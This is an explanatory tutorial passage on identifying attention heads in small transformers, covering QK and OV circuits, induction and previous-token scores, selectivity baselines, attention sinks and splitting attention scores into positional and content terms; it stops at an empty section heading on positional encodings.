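# How to identify attention heads in small transformers from their attention patterns and OV circuits

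## What an attention head reads, moves and writes

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks). In the form that most language models use, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Much of the calculation treats each position in the sequence separately, but attention heads, which are units of a transformer layer, copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A model without heads could predict the next token only from the current one.

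Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out, step by step, what a trained network computes. They have found that quite a few attention heads do jobs simple enough to name. For example, a head may nearly always attend to the previous token, pick out certain tokens wherever they appear, or continue a phrase that has already occurred. Identifying a head means finding out which job it does, mainly from its attention pattern and its OV circuit. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed a notation for both in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study of very small transformers.

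### From a token to a prediction

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat", with one token per word, and the model has to predict what follows "sat". The model first looks up the vector for "sat" in the embedding matrix, $W_E$, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. In a typical model from the 2021 study, this vector has 768 numbers.

That vector is the starting content of the residual stream at the position of "sat". The residual stream is the vector that the model keeps at each token position. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, so the final stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers. A layer can remove something only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads do this.

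An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. For the position of "sat", each head computes a number called an attention score for each of "The", "cat" and "sat". Here "sat" is the destination token, the one that attends, and all three words are possible source tokens, since a token can attend to itself. The causal mask stops "sat" from attending to later tokens. The model learns by predicting the next token at every position of a text at once, so without the mask a head could copy the answer from a later position.

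The head then turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. If $s_{i,j}$ is the score that destination $i$ gives to source $j$, the weight is

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

With scores of 0, 2 and 0 for the three words, "cat" gets about 79% of the attention and the other two get just under 11% each. Scores of 5, 7 and 5 would give the same weights, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores in the same row. The attention pattern is the table of all these weights, with one row for each destination token, and each row sums to 1.

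Using the weights, the head mixes information from the three positions and adds the result to the residual stream at "sat". In most transformers, a feed-forward layer, or MLP, then processes each position separately, and this attention-and-MLP pair repeats in each layer. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, $W_U$, converts the final vector into logits, which are the model's scores for each candidate next token. A second softmax, over the whole vocabulary, turns the logits into probabilities.

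Because the unembedding is a linear map, the logits are also a sum, with one term for the original embedding and one for each head and each MLP. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes out this sum in full. We can therefore ask how much a single head directly added to the logit of "on". What it contributed indirectly, by changing the input of later layers, is a separate and harder question. In a model with no layers, only the term $W_U W_E$ is left, and the best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, which describe how likely each token is to follow each other token.

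### Where a head attends and what it moves

The usual description of a head has more parts than it needs. From the residual vector $x_i$ at each position the head makes a query $W_Q x_i$, a key $W_K x_i$ and a value $W_V x_i$. The score is the dot product of the destination's query with the source's key. The head averages the values according to the attention weights, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the size of the residual stream. (Standard implementations also divide each score by the square root of the head's size, which is 8 for a head of 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues leave this constant out, and one can absorb it into $W_Q$.)

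Multiplying the steps together gives something shorter. Let $x$ be the matrix that has one column for each position. Then, with the softmax running along each row and including the mask,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x^T W_Q^T W_K x)$$

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $h(x)_i$ is what the head adds at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues write the second line as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V) \cdot x$, meaning that $A$ acts across positions while $W_O W_V$ acts on each vector by itself. Whether the head first transforms the vectors and then mixes them, or the other way round, makes no difference to the result.

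The four matrices combine into two products. The QK circuit, $W_Q^T W_K$, takes the residual vectors at two positions and returns a score, so it determines *where* the head attends. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, takes the vector at an attended position and returns the vector that the head adds at the destination, so it determines *what* the head moves. Two heads with identical attention patterns could therefore write completely different vectors.

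The products are also better to inspect than the four separate matrices, whose entries are partly arbitrary. Multiplying every key by an invertible matrix and every query by the transpose of its inverse leaves all the dot products unchanged, so a single coordinate of a key or query need not mean anything. In a typical 2021 model, both products are 768 by 768, but their rank is at most 64, the size of the head. A head therefore reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, and two heads can easily write to parts that do not overlap.

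The residual stream entering a first-layer head holds only token embeddings, so both circuits can be written in terms of vocabulary tokens. The expanded QK matrix, $W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_E$, gives a score for every pair of destination and source tokens. The expanded OV matrix, $W_U W_O W_V W_E$, gives the direct effect of every attended token on every next-token logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to read in full.

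The two matrices differ in how much context they leave out. How strongly "sat" attends to "cat" depends on both words and, through the softmax, on every other word "sat" can attend to. For a given amount of attention to "cat", the effect on the logits depends only on "cat". If two destination tokens each attend to "cat" with a weight of 0.5, "cat" changes the logits by the same amount at both positions.

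### Holding the attention patterns fixed

The QK and OV circuits share an input, so changing one token in the text changes both the attention weights and the vectors those weights mix. Elhage and colleagues separate the two effects with a thought experiment in which the model runs twice on the same text. The first run records every head's attention pattern. In the second run, the recorded patterns replace those the QK circuits would compute, so $A$ is a table of constants. In an attention-only model (a transformer without MLP layers), only matrix multiplication and addition remain, and the logits become a linear function of the tokens.

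For a one-layer model the logits at position $i$ are then

$$W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{i,j}\; W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E\, t_j$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $t_j$ is a vector with a 1 in the place of the $j$-th token and zeros everywhere else. In words: each source token contributes its own column of the expanded OV matrix, multiplied by the attention it receives, and the contributions add up without interacting. A second layer brings extra terms for information that passes through two heads in turn. The function stays linear.

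This is exact only if we ignore layer normalization. Before each layer reads a residual vector, most transformers subtract the vector's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and shift. The division is hard to account for because the divisor depends on the vector. Elhage and colleagues fold the other steps into neighbouring weights and treat the division as a variable factor on each path through the model. Some evidence now suggests that this factor matters little. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, 2025) reports removing layer normalization from every model in the GPT-2 family (OpenAI's language models of 2019) with only a small increase in loss, 0.03 for the largest, GPT-2 XL. In the resulting models, multiplying a head's output by the unembedding gives its exact direct effect on the logits. But removing layer normalization changes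 the model slightly, so the result supports the approximation without proving it harmless in the original.

Researchers also freeze attention patterns in models larger than toy models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call this a standard approach and use it on an 18-layer language model, where they also freeze the normalization denominators. Their method captures the OV circuits but ignores the QK circuits, which can leave out an important part of the explanation. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a prompt about visiting Aunt Sally that ends after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, continues with "Sally". With the patterns frozen, the trace leads straight from the first "Sally" to the prediction. This is correct but explains very little,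 because it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word.

Kamath and colleagues analyze the QK circuit using the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is bilinear: it is linear in either the source or the destination vector when the other is fixed. If each residual vector can be written as a sum of interpretable parts, the score is a sum of terms that each pair one part of the destination vector with one part of the source vector. Even a complete breakdown of one score does not determine the attention weight, because the weight also depends on the scores at all the other positions.

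### Why the work began with one and two layers

An MLP applies a nonlinear function to its neurons, so it remains nonlinear even when the attention patterns are frozen. Elhage and colleagues said they left MLPs out partly because they had had much less success in understanding them, and they described the omission as a major weakness of their work. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer. Omitting them made the models simple enough to write as one equation, which was not realistic for GPT-3, with its 96 layers alternating attention and MLPs.

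A standard transformer needs at least two layers for one head to use another's output, because heads in the same layer all read the same residual stream. In a one-layer attention-only model, a head's score for a source token can therefore depend only on the source and destination tokens and their positions. Heads in a second layer read a stream to which the first layer has already added, so their scores can also depend on other tokens, such as the one before the source token. Induction heads rely on this, so one-layer models do not develop them.

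The 2021 models typically had 12 heads per layer, each with 64 dimensions (hence the 768), and a context of 2,048 tokens. One example was larger, with 32 heads of 128 dimensions. The models added a sinusoidal position signal only where a head computes its queries and keys, whereas many transformers add a position vector to the residual stream at the start, where every later component can read it. Position could therefore influence where a head attends, but the OV circuit never received the signal directly, which separates "where" from "what" more cleanly than in many other transformers. The expanded QK matrix contains only tokens, so it may show nothing for a head that attends purely by distance.

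### Measuring what a model gains from context

Much of the interest in induction heads comes from their connection with in-context learning, a phrase with two meanings. It can mean picking up a task, such as translation or arithmetic, from a few worked examples in the prompt, or it can mean predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the second meaning, which doesn't require choosing tasks, and defines an in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

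A model that benefits from context has a negative score by that definition. Elsewhere in the paper, Olsson and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and report roughly 0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm) late in training for models of many sizes, except the one-layer model. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking a geometric average. They admit that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices did not change their conclusions. The 500th token is near the end of a 512-token context, and by the 50th the language and type of document are usually clear.

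The score is a heuristic, and because it is a difference, a model can improve it by getting worse at predicting token 50. It may also be a poor guide to in-context learning in the first sense. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* cites evidence from Yin and colleagues (2025) that induction heads strongly influence the score, but that the score correlates poorly with performance on in-context tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) traces the first evidence for the role of induction heads to small attention-only models, in which the heads appeared during training at the same time as this score improved. That evidence concerns better prediction late in a text, so a claim about learning tasks from examples needs separate support.

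### Three labels for heads

A *positional head* attends to tokens based mainly on their distance from the destination token. The most common example is the previous-token head, which attends to the token immediately before the destination. A *content-based head* attends based mainly on which tokens are present. An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's logit.

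The first two labels describe what drives attention. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025), which uses "symbolic" for content-based, classes a head as positional on a given input if its attention scores depend only on the source position and not on the key vector there, and as symbolic if they depend only on the key vector. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) describes the same contrast informally. When the input tokens are shuffled, a positional head's attention stays at the same positions, while a symbolic head's attention moves with the tokens. Neither definition involves the OV circuit. A previous-token head keeps that label whether it copies the token it attends to, suppresses it, or writes something that only a later head can use.

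Position and content can both influence where a single head attends. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates each attention weight in the first layer of GPT-2 Small as a positional factor multiplied by a content factor, rescaled so that the row sums to 1. The positional factor favours nearby tokens in some of these heads and is nearly flat across the sequence in others, where attention depends mainly on content.

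"Induction" is a different sort of label because it covers both where a head attends and what it writes. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two behaviors it must show on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The first is prefix matching, which means attending to a token because the token before it matches the current one. The second is copying, which means raising the logit of the attended token. An attention pattern can supply evidence only for prefix matching. A head with the same pattern that lowered the logits of the attended tokens would not be an induction head.

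## Scoring attention patterns on chosen inputs

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer produces 24 attention patterns for every text it reads, and on a text of 256 tokens each pattern holds almost 33,000 weights. Plotting a few patterns gives a first idea of what the heads do, but to compare heads, researchers reduce each pattern to a handful of numbers. They run the model on chosen inputs, record every pattern, and average the attention on tokens that fit a rule, such as "the token just before the destination". This gives one score for each head and rule. Which heads get a label can depend quite a lot on the inputs and the cut-off score.

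### Random tokens and ordinary text

Ordinary text shows what a head does on the kind of input the model was trained on, but it usually leaves several explanations open. Suppose a story mentions "Harry Potter", and at a later "Harry" a head attends to the earlier "Potter". The head may have matched the two occurrences of "Harry", or it may favour surnames, rare words, or any earlier word that could plausibly come next. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads using repeated random sequences to exclude heads that merely attend to plausible next words.

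A repeated random sequence is a string of tokens drawn independently at random and shown two or more times. Grammar and topic don't help predict these tokens, so during the second showing, the next token can be predicted only from the first showing. If a head then puts most of its attention on the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token, it very probably found that token by matching the two copies.

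A head can also pass the test by using position alone. With a repeated block of 50 tokens, the token after the earlier copy is always 49 positions back, so a head that always attended 49 positions back would get a perfect score. Running the test with several block lengths catches such a head, though separating position from content in general takes more work.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses a sparser design to find heads in models with at least 124 million parameters. Each of its 2,000 sequences has 256 tokens, made up of filler, a random pair A B, more filler and a final A. Only the final A counts as a destination, so each sequence yields one measurement, whereas a repeated block yields one for every token in its second copy.

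Random tokens can't reveal a head that responds to particular words or to grammar. A head that attends from pronouns to nouns, for instance, would score low on random tokens even if it were active on ordinary text. According to a Transformer Circuits Thread article on HeadVis, a tool for visualizing attention heads, heads can behave quite differently on a broad range of text than on a specific dataset. A high score on random tokens is evidence that a head can perform a certain function, but the head may perform others as well.

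A compromise is to use ordinary text but score only the positions where the next token has already appeared. Xu did this as a check on OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters at a time. Removing the four heads found using random sequences reduced accuracy at those positions 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers. So, at least in this model, the heads that scored high on random tokens also mattered for repetition in real text.

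### Six scores on one short sequence

All the usual scores have the same form. Let $D$ be the set of $N$ destination positions that we want to score, and let $\tau(i)$ be the set of target positions for destination $i$. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in D}\ \sum_{j \in \tau(i)} A_{i,j}$$

which is the average share of attention that goes to the targets. The scores differ only in their targets and in the rows they include.

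Take the sequence START K R M Z K R M Z, with positions numbered from 0 to 8. The second K is at position 5. Suppose that its row of the attention pattern, for positions 0 to 5, is 0.20, 0.05, 0.65, 0.03, 0.04, 0.03. With $t_i$ for the token at position $i$, the six scores for this row are:

| Score | Targets for destination $i$ | Targets for the second K | Score in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | $i-1$ | 4 | 0.04 |
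| Duplicate-token | every $j < i$ with $t_j = t_i$ | 1 | 0.05 |
| Induction (prefix-matching) | every $j \le i$ with $t_{j-1} = t_i$ | 2 | 0.65 |
| First-token | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Self | $i$ | 5 | 0.03 |
| Local-window | $i-5$ to $i-2$ | 0 to 3 | 0.93 in total |

The duplicate-token target is the earlier K, and the induction target is the R right after it. Because the two targets are adjacent, an off-by-one error in the code can make it mistake one type of head for the other. In a plot of the attention pattern, the targets appear as separate diagonal stripes. If the block is four tokens long, the duplicate-token stripe is four positions behind the destination and the induction stripe is three positions behind.

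The local-window score of 0.93 is misleading because the sequence is so short that the window contains both START and the induction target. A head that matches tokens at any distance therefore looks like one that attends to nearby tokens. Real tests need blocks much longer than the window. Studies also define this score differently. Xu averages the attention over the window's four positions, which would give 0.23 here and can never exceed 0.25, while others sum it.

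We compute the duplicate-token and induction scores only over the second repetition, because the first K, R, M and Z have no earlier copies. If we counted those rows as zeros, a perfect induction head would score 0.5 over positions 1 to 8, and the same head would score 0.67 if the block appeared three times. Leaving those rows out gives the head a score of 1 in both cases.

The previous-token score can include every row from position 1 onwards, but the early rows inflate it. At position 1 a token can attend only to itself and to START, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives START, the previous token, a weight of 0.5. Using long sequences or leaving out the early rows reduces this effect.

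Olsson and colleagues averaged each of their scores over 10 examples. The scores formed a continuum with no sharp division between induction heads and other heads, though a clear subset scored far above chance. In their small attention-only models, the prefix-matching score also agreed well with a measure computed mostly from the weights. That measure uses an example text only to estimate how strongly each earlier head attends to the previous token. The agreement is reassuring because the weight-based measure depends much less on the choice of test sequence.

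A repeated block also can't show how much of the earlier text a head matches. At the second R in the example, a head that looks for an earlier R and a head that looks for an earlier K R both attend to M. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that the induction heads in his two-layer models responded to longer matches. The induction score credits these heads but doesn't distinguish them from heads that match only one token.

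### Baselines and thresholds

If the second K spread its attention evenly over the six available positions, each would get 1/6, or about 0.17. The induction target's score of 0.65 is 3.9 times that. In a row of 256 tokens, the even share is about 0.004, so the same score would be about 166 times the baseline. The raw score measures how much of a head's attention goes to the target. The ratio to the baseline measures how unusual that is, but it depends on the length of the row and the choice of baseline.

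Xu classifies heads by their selectivity, the attention to a target divided by a baseline. The six classes correspond to the six scores above. Each head gets the class in which its selectivity is highest, if that selectivity is at least 30. A head must reach 50 to count as part of a model's induction circuit, and 100 to count as part of its previous-token circuit.

The paper prints the baseline as $1/(T-k)$, where $T$ is the number of tokens and $k$ the number of targets, but its reported results can't have come from that baseline. Attention to the targets is at most 1, so the ratio can't exceed $T-k$, which is 255 for one target in a sequence of 256 tokens. Yet the paper reports a previous-token selectivity of 27,776 for a head in a 124-million-parameter model and about 98 million for a head in Pythia 1B, one of EleutherAI's research models.

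Other parts of this work point to a different calculation. A table for a smaller model in the same paper divides the attention to the target by the head's measured attention to other positions, which is 0.003 or 0.004. In a companion paper, Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, describes selectivity as mean attention to the target relative to a "uniform-other baseline". Another, Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, mentions baseline values too small for 16-bit arithmetic, which could not happen with a constant of 1/255. The baseline was therefore almost certainly the average attention that the head really paid to the other positions:

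$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{mean attention to a target position}}{\text{mean attention to an "other" position}}$$

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* doesn't specify which positions count as "other", and the choice makes a large difference. Here is the row for the second K again, with four possible baselines:

| Baseline | Value | Ratio for the induction target |
|---|---|---|
| $1/(T-k)$, as printed, with $T=6$ and $k=1$ | 0.200 | 3.3 |
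| Even share of all six positions | 0.167 | 3.9 |
| Mean attention to the other five positions | 0.070 | 9.3 |
| The same mean without START | 0.038 | 17.3 |

Suppose that selectivity compares the target with every other position. If a head gives a fraction $a$ of its attention to one target among 256 tokens, its selectivity is $255a/(1-a)$. The cut-off of 30 then corresponds to about 10% of the attention, 50 to 16%, and 100 to 28%. These cut-offs are fairly low, so a head can qualify as an induction head while most of its attention goes elsewhere. When nearly all the attention goes to the target, selectivity grows enormously over differences that hardly matter. A selectivity of 27,776 corresponds to 99.1% of the attention, and 98 million to 99.9997%.

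In sequences of 64 tokens, the same cut-offs would be much stricter. A selectivity of 30 would require 32% of the attention, and a selectivity of 50 would require 44%. A threshold is therefore meaningful only if the length of the test sequences is also given.

A more principled way to set a lower limit is to compute the score for a meaningless target. Xu recomputed induction selectivity 500 times per model with randomly chosen positions as the target. The 99th percentile of these scores is a usable noise floor, which Xu found to be between 1.5 and 2.1 at five points in the training of Pythia 1B. The maximum varied too much to use, from 7 to 767, because a random position was occasionally the one that a head strongly preferred.

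The cut-off of 50 came from an experiment on Pythia 410M. Eleven heads had an induction selectivity of at least 50, and zeroing their outputs reduced accuracy on the random sequences from 3.7% to zero. Xu then checked the same cut-off on three larger models. In Pythia 1B, it selects three heads. Removing them eliminates 94% of the accuracy, and also removing three heads that score between 30 and 50 brings this to 99%. In OLMo 1B, two heads above 100 account for nearly all of the accuracy. The cut-off works reasonably well in these models, but the evidence is limited. Even with all its heads intact, OLMo 1B predicts the right token in only 1% of the 2,000 sequences, or about 20.

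Measuring at a single position also introduces some error. When Xu repeated the classification at five positions in the 124-million-parameter model, 7 of 9 previous-token heads and 11 of 14 self-attending heads kept their labels at all five. Most of the others switched between those two classes. Scoring many rows, as with a repeated block, makes this error less likely.

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) use raw scores and ordinary text in *Through the Bottleneck*. They trained a 114-million-parameter model on web pages, code and mathematics, then on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. The study is mainly about the model's design, in which the keys and values of all heads in a layer come from one compressed vector per token. They computed four scores for each of the 192 heads on 50 story passages of 64 tokens: previous-token, induction, first-token, and attention within a five-token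 window.

Their three best previous-token heads scored between 0.95 and 0.97. Attention spread evenly would give about 0.06 in passages of that length, so there is little doubt about these labels. The five heads they label as induction heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25. These scores still stand out, because all five heads are in one layer and no other layer has comparable scores. But on ordinary text we can't tell whether a head attends to the token after the earlier copy because of the match or because of something else about that token.

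We also should not compare 0.25 on a story with 0.65 on a repeated block. Many tokens in a 64-token story have no earlier copy, and counting those rows as zeros would lower the score. When a common word like "the" recurs, different words usually follow it, so it may be sensible for a head to ignore some of the matches. Under Xu's rule, the result would also depend on the sequence length. A head that gives 25% of its attention to a single target has a selectivity of 21 in a 64-token sequence and 85 in a 256-token one, so it would fail the cut-off of 50 in the first case and pass in the second. None of the four scores measures what a head writes, so under the two-part definition of an induction head, the five heads are good candidates whose copying still needs checking.

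One can also rank the heads instead of setting a numerical cut-off. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) considered the ten highest-scoring heads in GPT-2 Small for each of two classes, previous-token and induction, and labelled those that had no label from earlier work. Ranking is convenient for comparing groups of heads, but this method selects ten heads per class whether the model has thirty of that type or none.

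A head can pass any of these rules and still not matter for the model's predictions. In an example from Xu, the model must complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". Some heads in Pythia 1B attend from the end of the sentence to the correct name, as one would expect of heads that supply the answer, but removing five of them raised the model's accuracy by 7 percentage points.

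### Attention parked on the first token

In the worked example, START got 20% of the attention although it has nothing to do with K. In many models, heads give the first token far more than that, which researchers call an attention sink. Xu counted heads whose strongest class was first-token, with a selectivity of at least 30, in three fully trained models of about one billion active parameters. These heads made up 58% of the heads in Pythia 1B, 76% in OLMoE 1B-7B and 81% in OLMo 1B.

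The usual explanation is that the softmax makes each row of an attention pattern sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. When an induction head reaches a token without an earlier copy, the first token is a convenient place to attend because the causal mask never hides it. For example, if the first token always has a score of 5, a match has a score of 8, and every other token has a score of 0, then the first token gets 60% of the attention among 100 tokens with no match. When a match appears, it gets 92% and the first token drops to 5%, so the head doesn't need a separate mechanism to switch itself off.

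Adam Scherlis's comment in the paper by Olsson and colleagues supports this picture for a two-layer attention-only model. He replaced an induction head's attention scores with a rule that attends to the first token and to exact matches. The rule recovered about 65% of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. In the three larger models, Xu found no first-token heads in the bottom two layers at any point in training, and attributes this to the architecture. Scherlis's result suggests that heads in a second layer can still attend to the first token by default, at least when there are only two layers.

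In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) worked out how the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 produces its sink. They took 300 excerpts of 40 tokens from film reviews, mathematics problems and code, and measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of each excerpt gave to the first token. They left out the first half because tokens there have few earlier tokens to attend to, which would inflate the result. Averaged over all heads in layers 4 to 11, the first token received 56% of the attention. Attention spread evenly would have given it about 3%.

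Their explanation starts with the query bias $b_Q$, a learned constant vector that GPT-2 adds to every query in a head. The bias gives the attention score a term, $b_Q^T W_K x_j$, that depends on the source token $j$ and is the same for every destination. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token's embedding, and the first layer's MLP turns the vector for the first position into one with a few extremely large coordinates. The key weights in later layers link these same coordinates to the query bias, so the first token gets a high score from every destination, whatever either token is.

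Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part of GPT-2's attention sink mechanism by changing it. Setting the query bias to zero cut attention to the first token from 56% to 25%. Giving the first token the second token's position vector cut attention to 2%. Erasing the first token's embedding but keeping its position vector changed nothing. Swapping the first two tokens' positional signals after the MLP had processed them cut attention to the first token to 4%, while swapping the unprocessed position vectors instead left it at 56%. The sink therefore depends on the first token's position, not on which word it is.

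This account doesn't apply directly to other models, because each of the three parts is missing from some architecture that still has sinks. An attention-only model, for example, has no MLP to enlarge the position vector. Ran-Milo and colleagues also don't explain why training produces sinks. They show how GPT-2 directs attention to the first token, which is compatible with the resting-place explanation but doesn't establish it.

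A head may attend mostly to the first token, as a sink, and still be important when there is a match. One head in Pythia 410M has a first-token selectivity of 287 and an induction selectivity of 124, so it counts as a first-token head if each head gets only its strongest label. When Xu removed only this head, induction performance fell by half. In models with many sinks, Xu therefore checks every head separately for induction, whatever its strongest label.

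### Weighting attention by the size of the value vector

An attention weight tells us how much of a token's value vector enters the mixture, but a large share of a tiny vector is still tiny. We can correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at the source:

$$\tilde A_{i,j} = A_{i,j}\,\lVert W_V x_j \rVert$$

This is a value-weighted attention pattern. A slightly better version uses $\lVert W_O W_V x_j \rVert$, the length of the vector that reaches the residual stream, because the output matrix can stretch some value vectors and shrink others.

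Suppose that for the head in the worked example this length is 0.2 for START and 2 for every other token. START's weight of 0.20 becomes 0.04, and the induction target's 0.65 becomes 1.30. The row sums to 1.64, so the induction target accounts for 79% of it and START for 2%. START contributes almost nothing, although the ordinary pattern made it look like the head's second most important source.

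The correction is even more useful in rows without a match. At the first M, the same head might give START 90% of its attention and divide the remaining 10% among the other tokens. The weighted entries are then 0.18 for START and 0.20 for the other tokens combined. They total 0.38, compared with 1.64 when there was a match, so the head is close to idle. It is best not to rescale the weighted rows to sum to 1, because every row would then look equally active.

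The length of the first token's value vector has to be measured for each head. If it is large, the head adds a substantial vector whenever it attends to the first token, so attention there does not mean the head is inactive. In models with a value bias, such as GPT-2, the bias should be left out of the lengths. The weights in a row sum to 1, so the bias adds the same vector to the head's output wherever the head attends, and including it would make every source token look more influential than it is. Lengths also ignore direction, and two long vectors can partly cancel when the head adds them.

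## Deciding whether position or content drives a head

We can't always tell from an attention pattern alone whether position or content drives a head. On K R M Z K R M Z, for instance, an induction head and a head that always attends three positions back have the same targets for every token in the second copy.

Ordinary text causes similar confusion because "of" often comes just before "the". A head that attends from "the" to "of" because of the words will therefore often attend to the previous token. In 2019, researchers described positional heads in translation models and in BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions. *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training* (Ke, He and Liu, 2020) cites visualizations from 2019 in which some heads concentrate on nearby words. Such visualizations show where the attention goes, but finding the cause requires either decomposing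 the attention score or changing the input so that position and content predict different patterns.

### Splitting the attention score

In GPT-2 and BERT, the vector at position $i$ starts as a sum, $x_i = w_i + p_i$, of a token embedding $w_i$ and a position vector $p_i$. With $W_{QK}$ for $W_Q^T W_K$, and leaving out layer normalization and biases, a first-layer attention score multiplies out to four terms:

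$$s_{i,j} = w_i^T W_{QK} w_j + w_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j + p_i^T W_{QK} w_j + p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j$$

The first is the token-token term, which depends only on the two tokens. If it produces most of the differences within a row, the head is content-based. The last is the position-position term, which depends only on their positions. A positional head gets its pattern from this term, but the term can also favour a fixed position, such as the first, so the head is positional only if the term depends mainly on the distance $i-j$.

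The two mixed terms are harder to interpret. The second makes a particular destination token attend more to some positions than to others. The third makes a particular source token attract more attention from some positions than from others. Neither depends on the distance between the two tokens, so a mixed term can't produce a preference for the nearest comma. A token-token preference for commas can produce it when added to a position-position preference for short distances.

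The average size of a term is a poor guide to its importance, because the softmax responds only to differences within a row. Suppose that the mixed terms are zero and the other two are as follows:

| | Three back | Two back | Previous token | Current token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-token | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Position-position | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total score | 4.0 | 5.1 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Attention | 0.7% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 1.9% |

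The token-token term is larger on average, but the previous token would still get 96% of the attention without it, and only 23% without the position-position term. Recomputing the softmax without each term in turn is therefore a better way to compare them than looking at their raw sizes.

Ke and colleagues plotted the four terms for a trained BERT model and found that the mixed terms looked nearly uniform, so they can't have influenced the attention weights much. They then trained a model without the mixed terms, and the average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 83.0 to 84.5. The new model also had separate query and key matrices for position and treated BERT's special first token differently, so the higher score doesn't prove that the mixed terms are harmful.

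After the first layer, the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, so we no longer have a ready-made position vector. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, estimate one by running a model on thousands of texts, averaging the vectors at each position, and subtracting the overall mean. The result is the position part, and what remains in a particular text is the context part. They can then expand the score in any layer as before. In the GPT-2 heads they examined, the position-position term produced attention to neighbouring tokens, while the context-context term produced attention to identical tokens and to the tokens that an induction head would copy.

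The method works better on GPT-2 than on Llama 2. On the same kind of web text, the size of the position part, relative to the vectors with the overall mean removed, averaged 0.84 across GPT-2's layers and 0.14 across Llama 2's. Llama 2 doesn't add position vectors to the residual stream, so averaging the stream can't recover most of the positional information its heads use.

### How a head finds a fixed offset

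A previous-token head has to attend from position 5 to position 4 and from position 91 to position 90, although the position vectors are different each time. Elhage and colleagues explain that one matrix can do this when the position vectors are sinusoidal, because moving along the sequence is then equivalent to rotating the position vector.

In the simplest case, the position vector has two coordinates, $p_t = (\cos t, \sin t)$, with angles in radians. Let $W_{QK}$ rotate a vector by one step, which here is one radian:

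$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos 1 & -\sin 1 \\ \sin 1 & \cos 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then $W_{QK}\,p_j = p_{j+1}$, so each source gets the position vector of the place after it. The score is

$$p_i^T W_{QK}\, p_j = \cos(i-1-j)$$

and it reaches its maximum of 1 when $j = i-1$. A rotation by $r$ steps would instead select the token $r$ positions back.

For the current token and the three before it, the scores are 0.54, 1, 0.54 and −0.42. After the softmax, the previous token gets only 40% of the attention. If we multiply $W_{QK}$ by 10, the previous token gets 98%, and the current token and the token two back get about 1% each. The scale of $W_{QK}$ therefore determines how sharply the head attends to the offset that the rotation selects.

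One frequency isn't enough for longer texts. A full turn takes $2\pi \approx 6.28$ positions, so the scores nearly repeat after six. The token seven back has a score of $\cos 6 = 0.96$ before scaling. In a row of eight tokens, it gets 40% of the attention, and the previous token gets 59%.

A slower rotation repeats later but distinguishes neighbours less well. A vector that turns by $2\pi/100$ per token would not repeat within 100 positions, but the target's neighbours would score 0.998. Keeping each neighbour's weight to 1% of the target's, as in the first example, would require a scale of about 2,300 instead of 10.

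Combining frequencies avoids this trade-off. If a second pair of coordinates turns by half a radian per token, with the same scale of 10, the previous token scores 1 on both pairs. The token seven positions back scores 0.96 on the first pair but −0.99 on the second, so it gets almost no attention, and the previous token's share of the eight-token row rises to 99%. The next near-repeat is 14 positions back, and adding pairs with slower rotations can move it further back.

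### Learned, sinusoidal and rotary encodings

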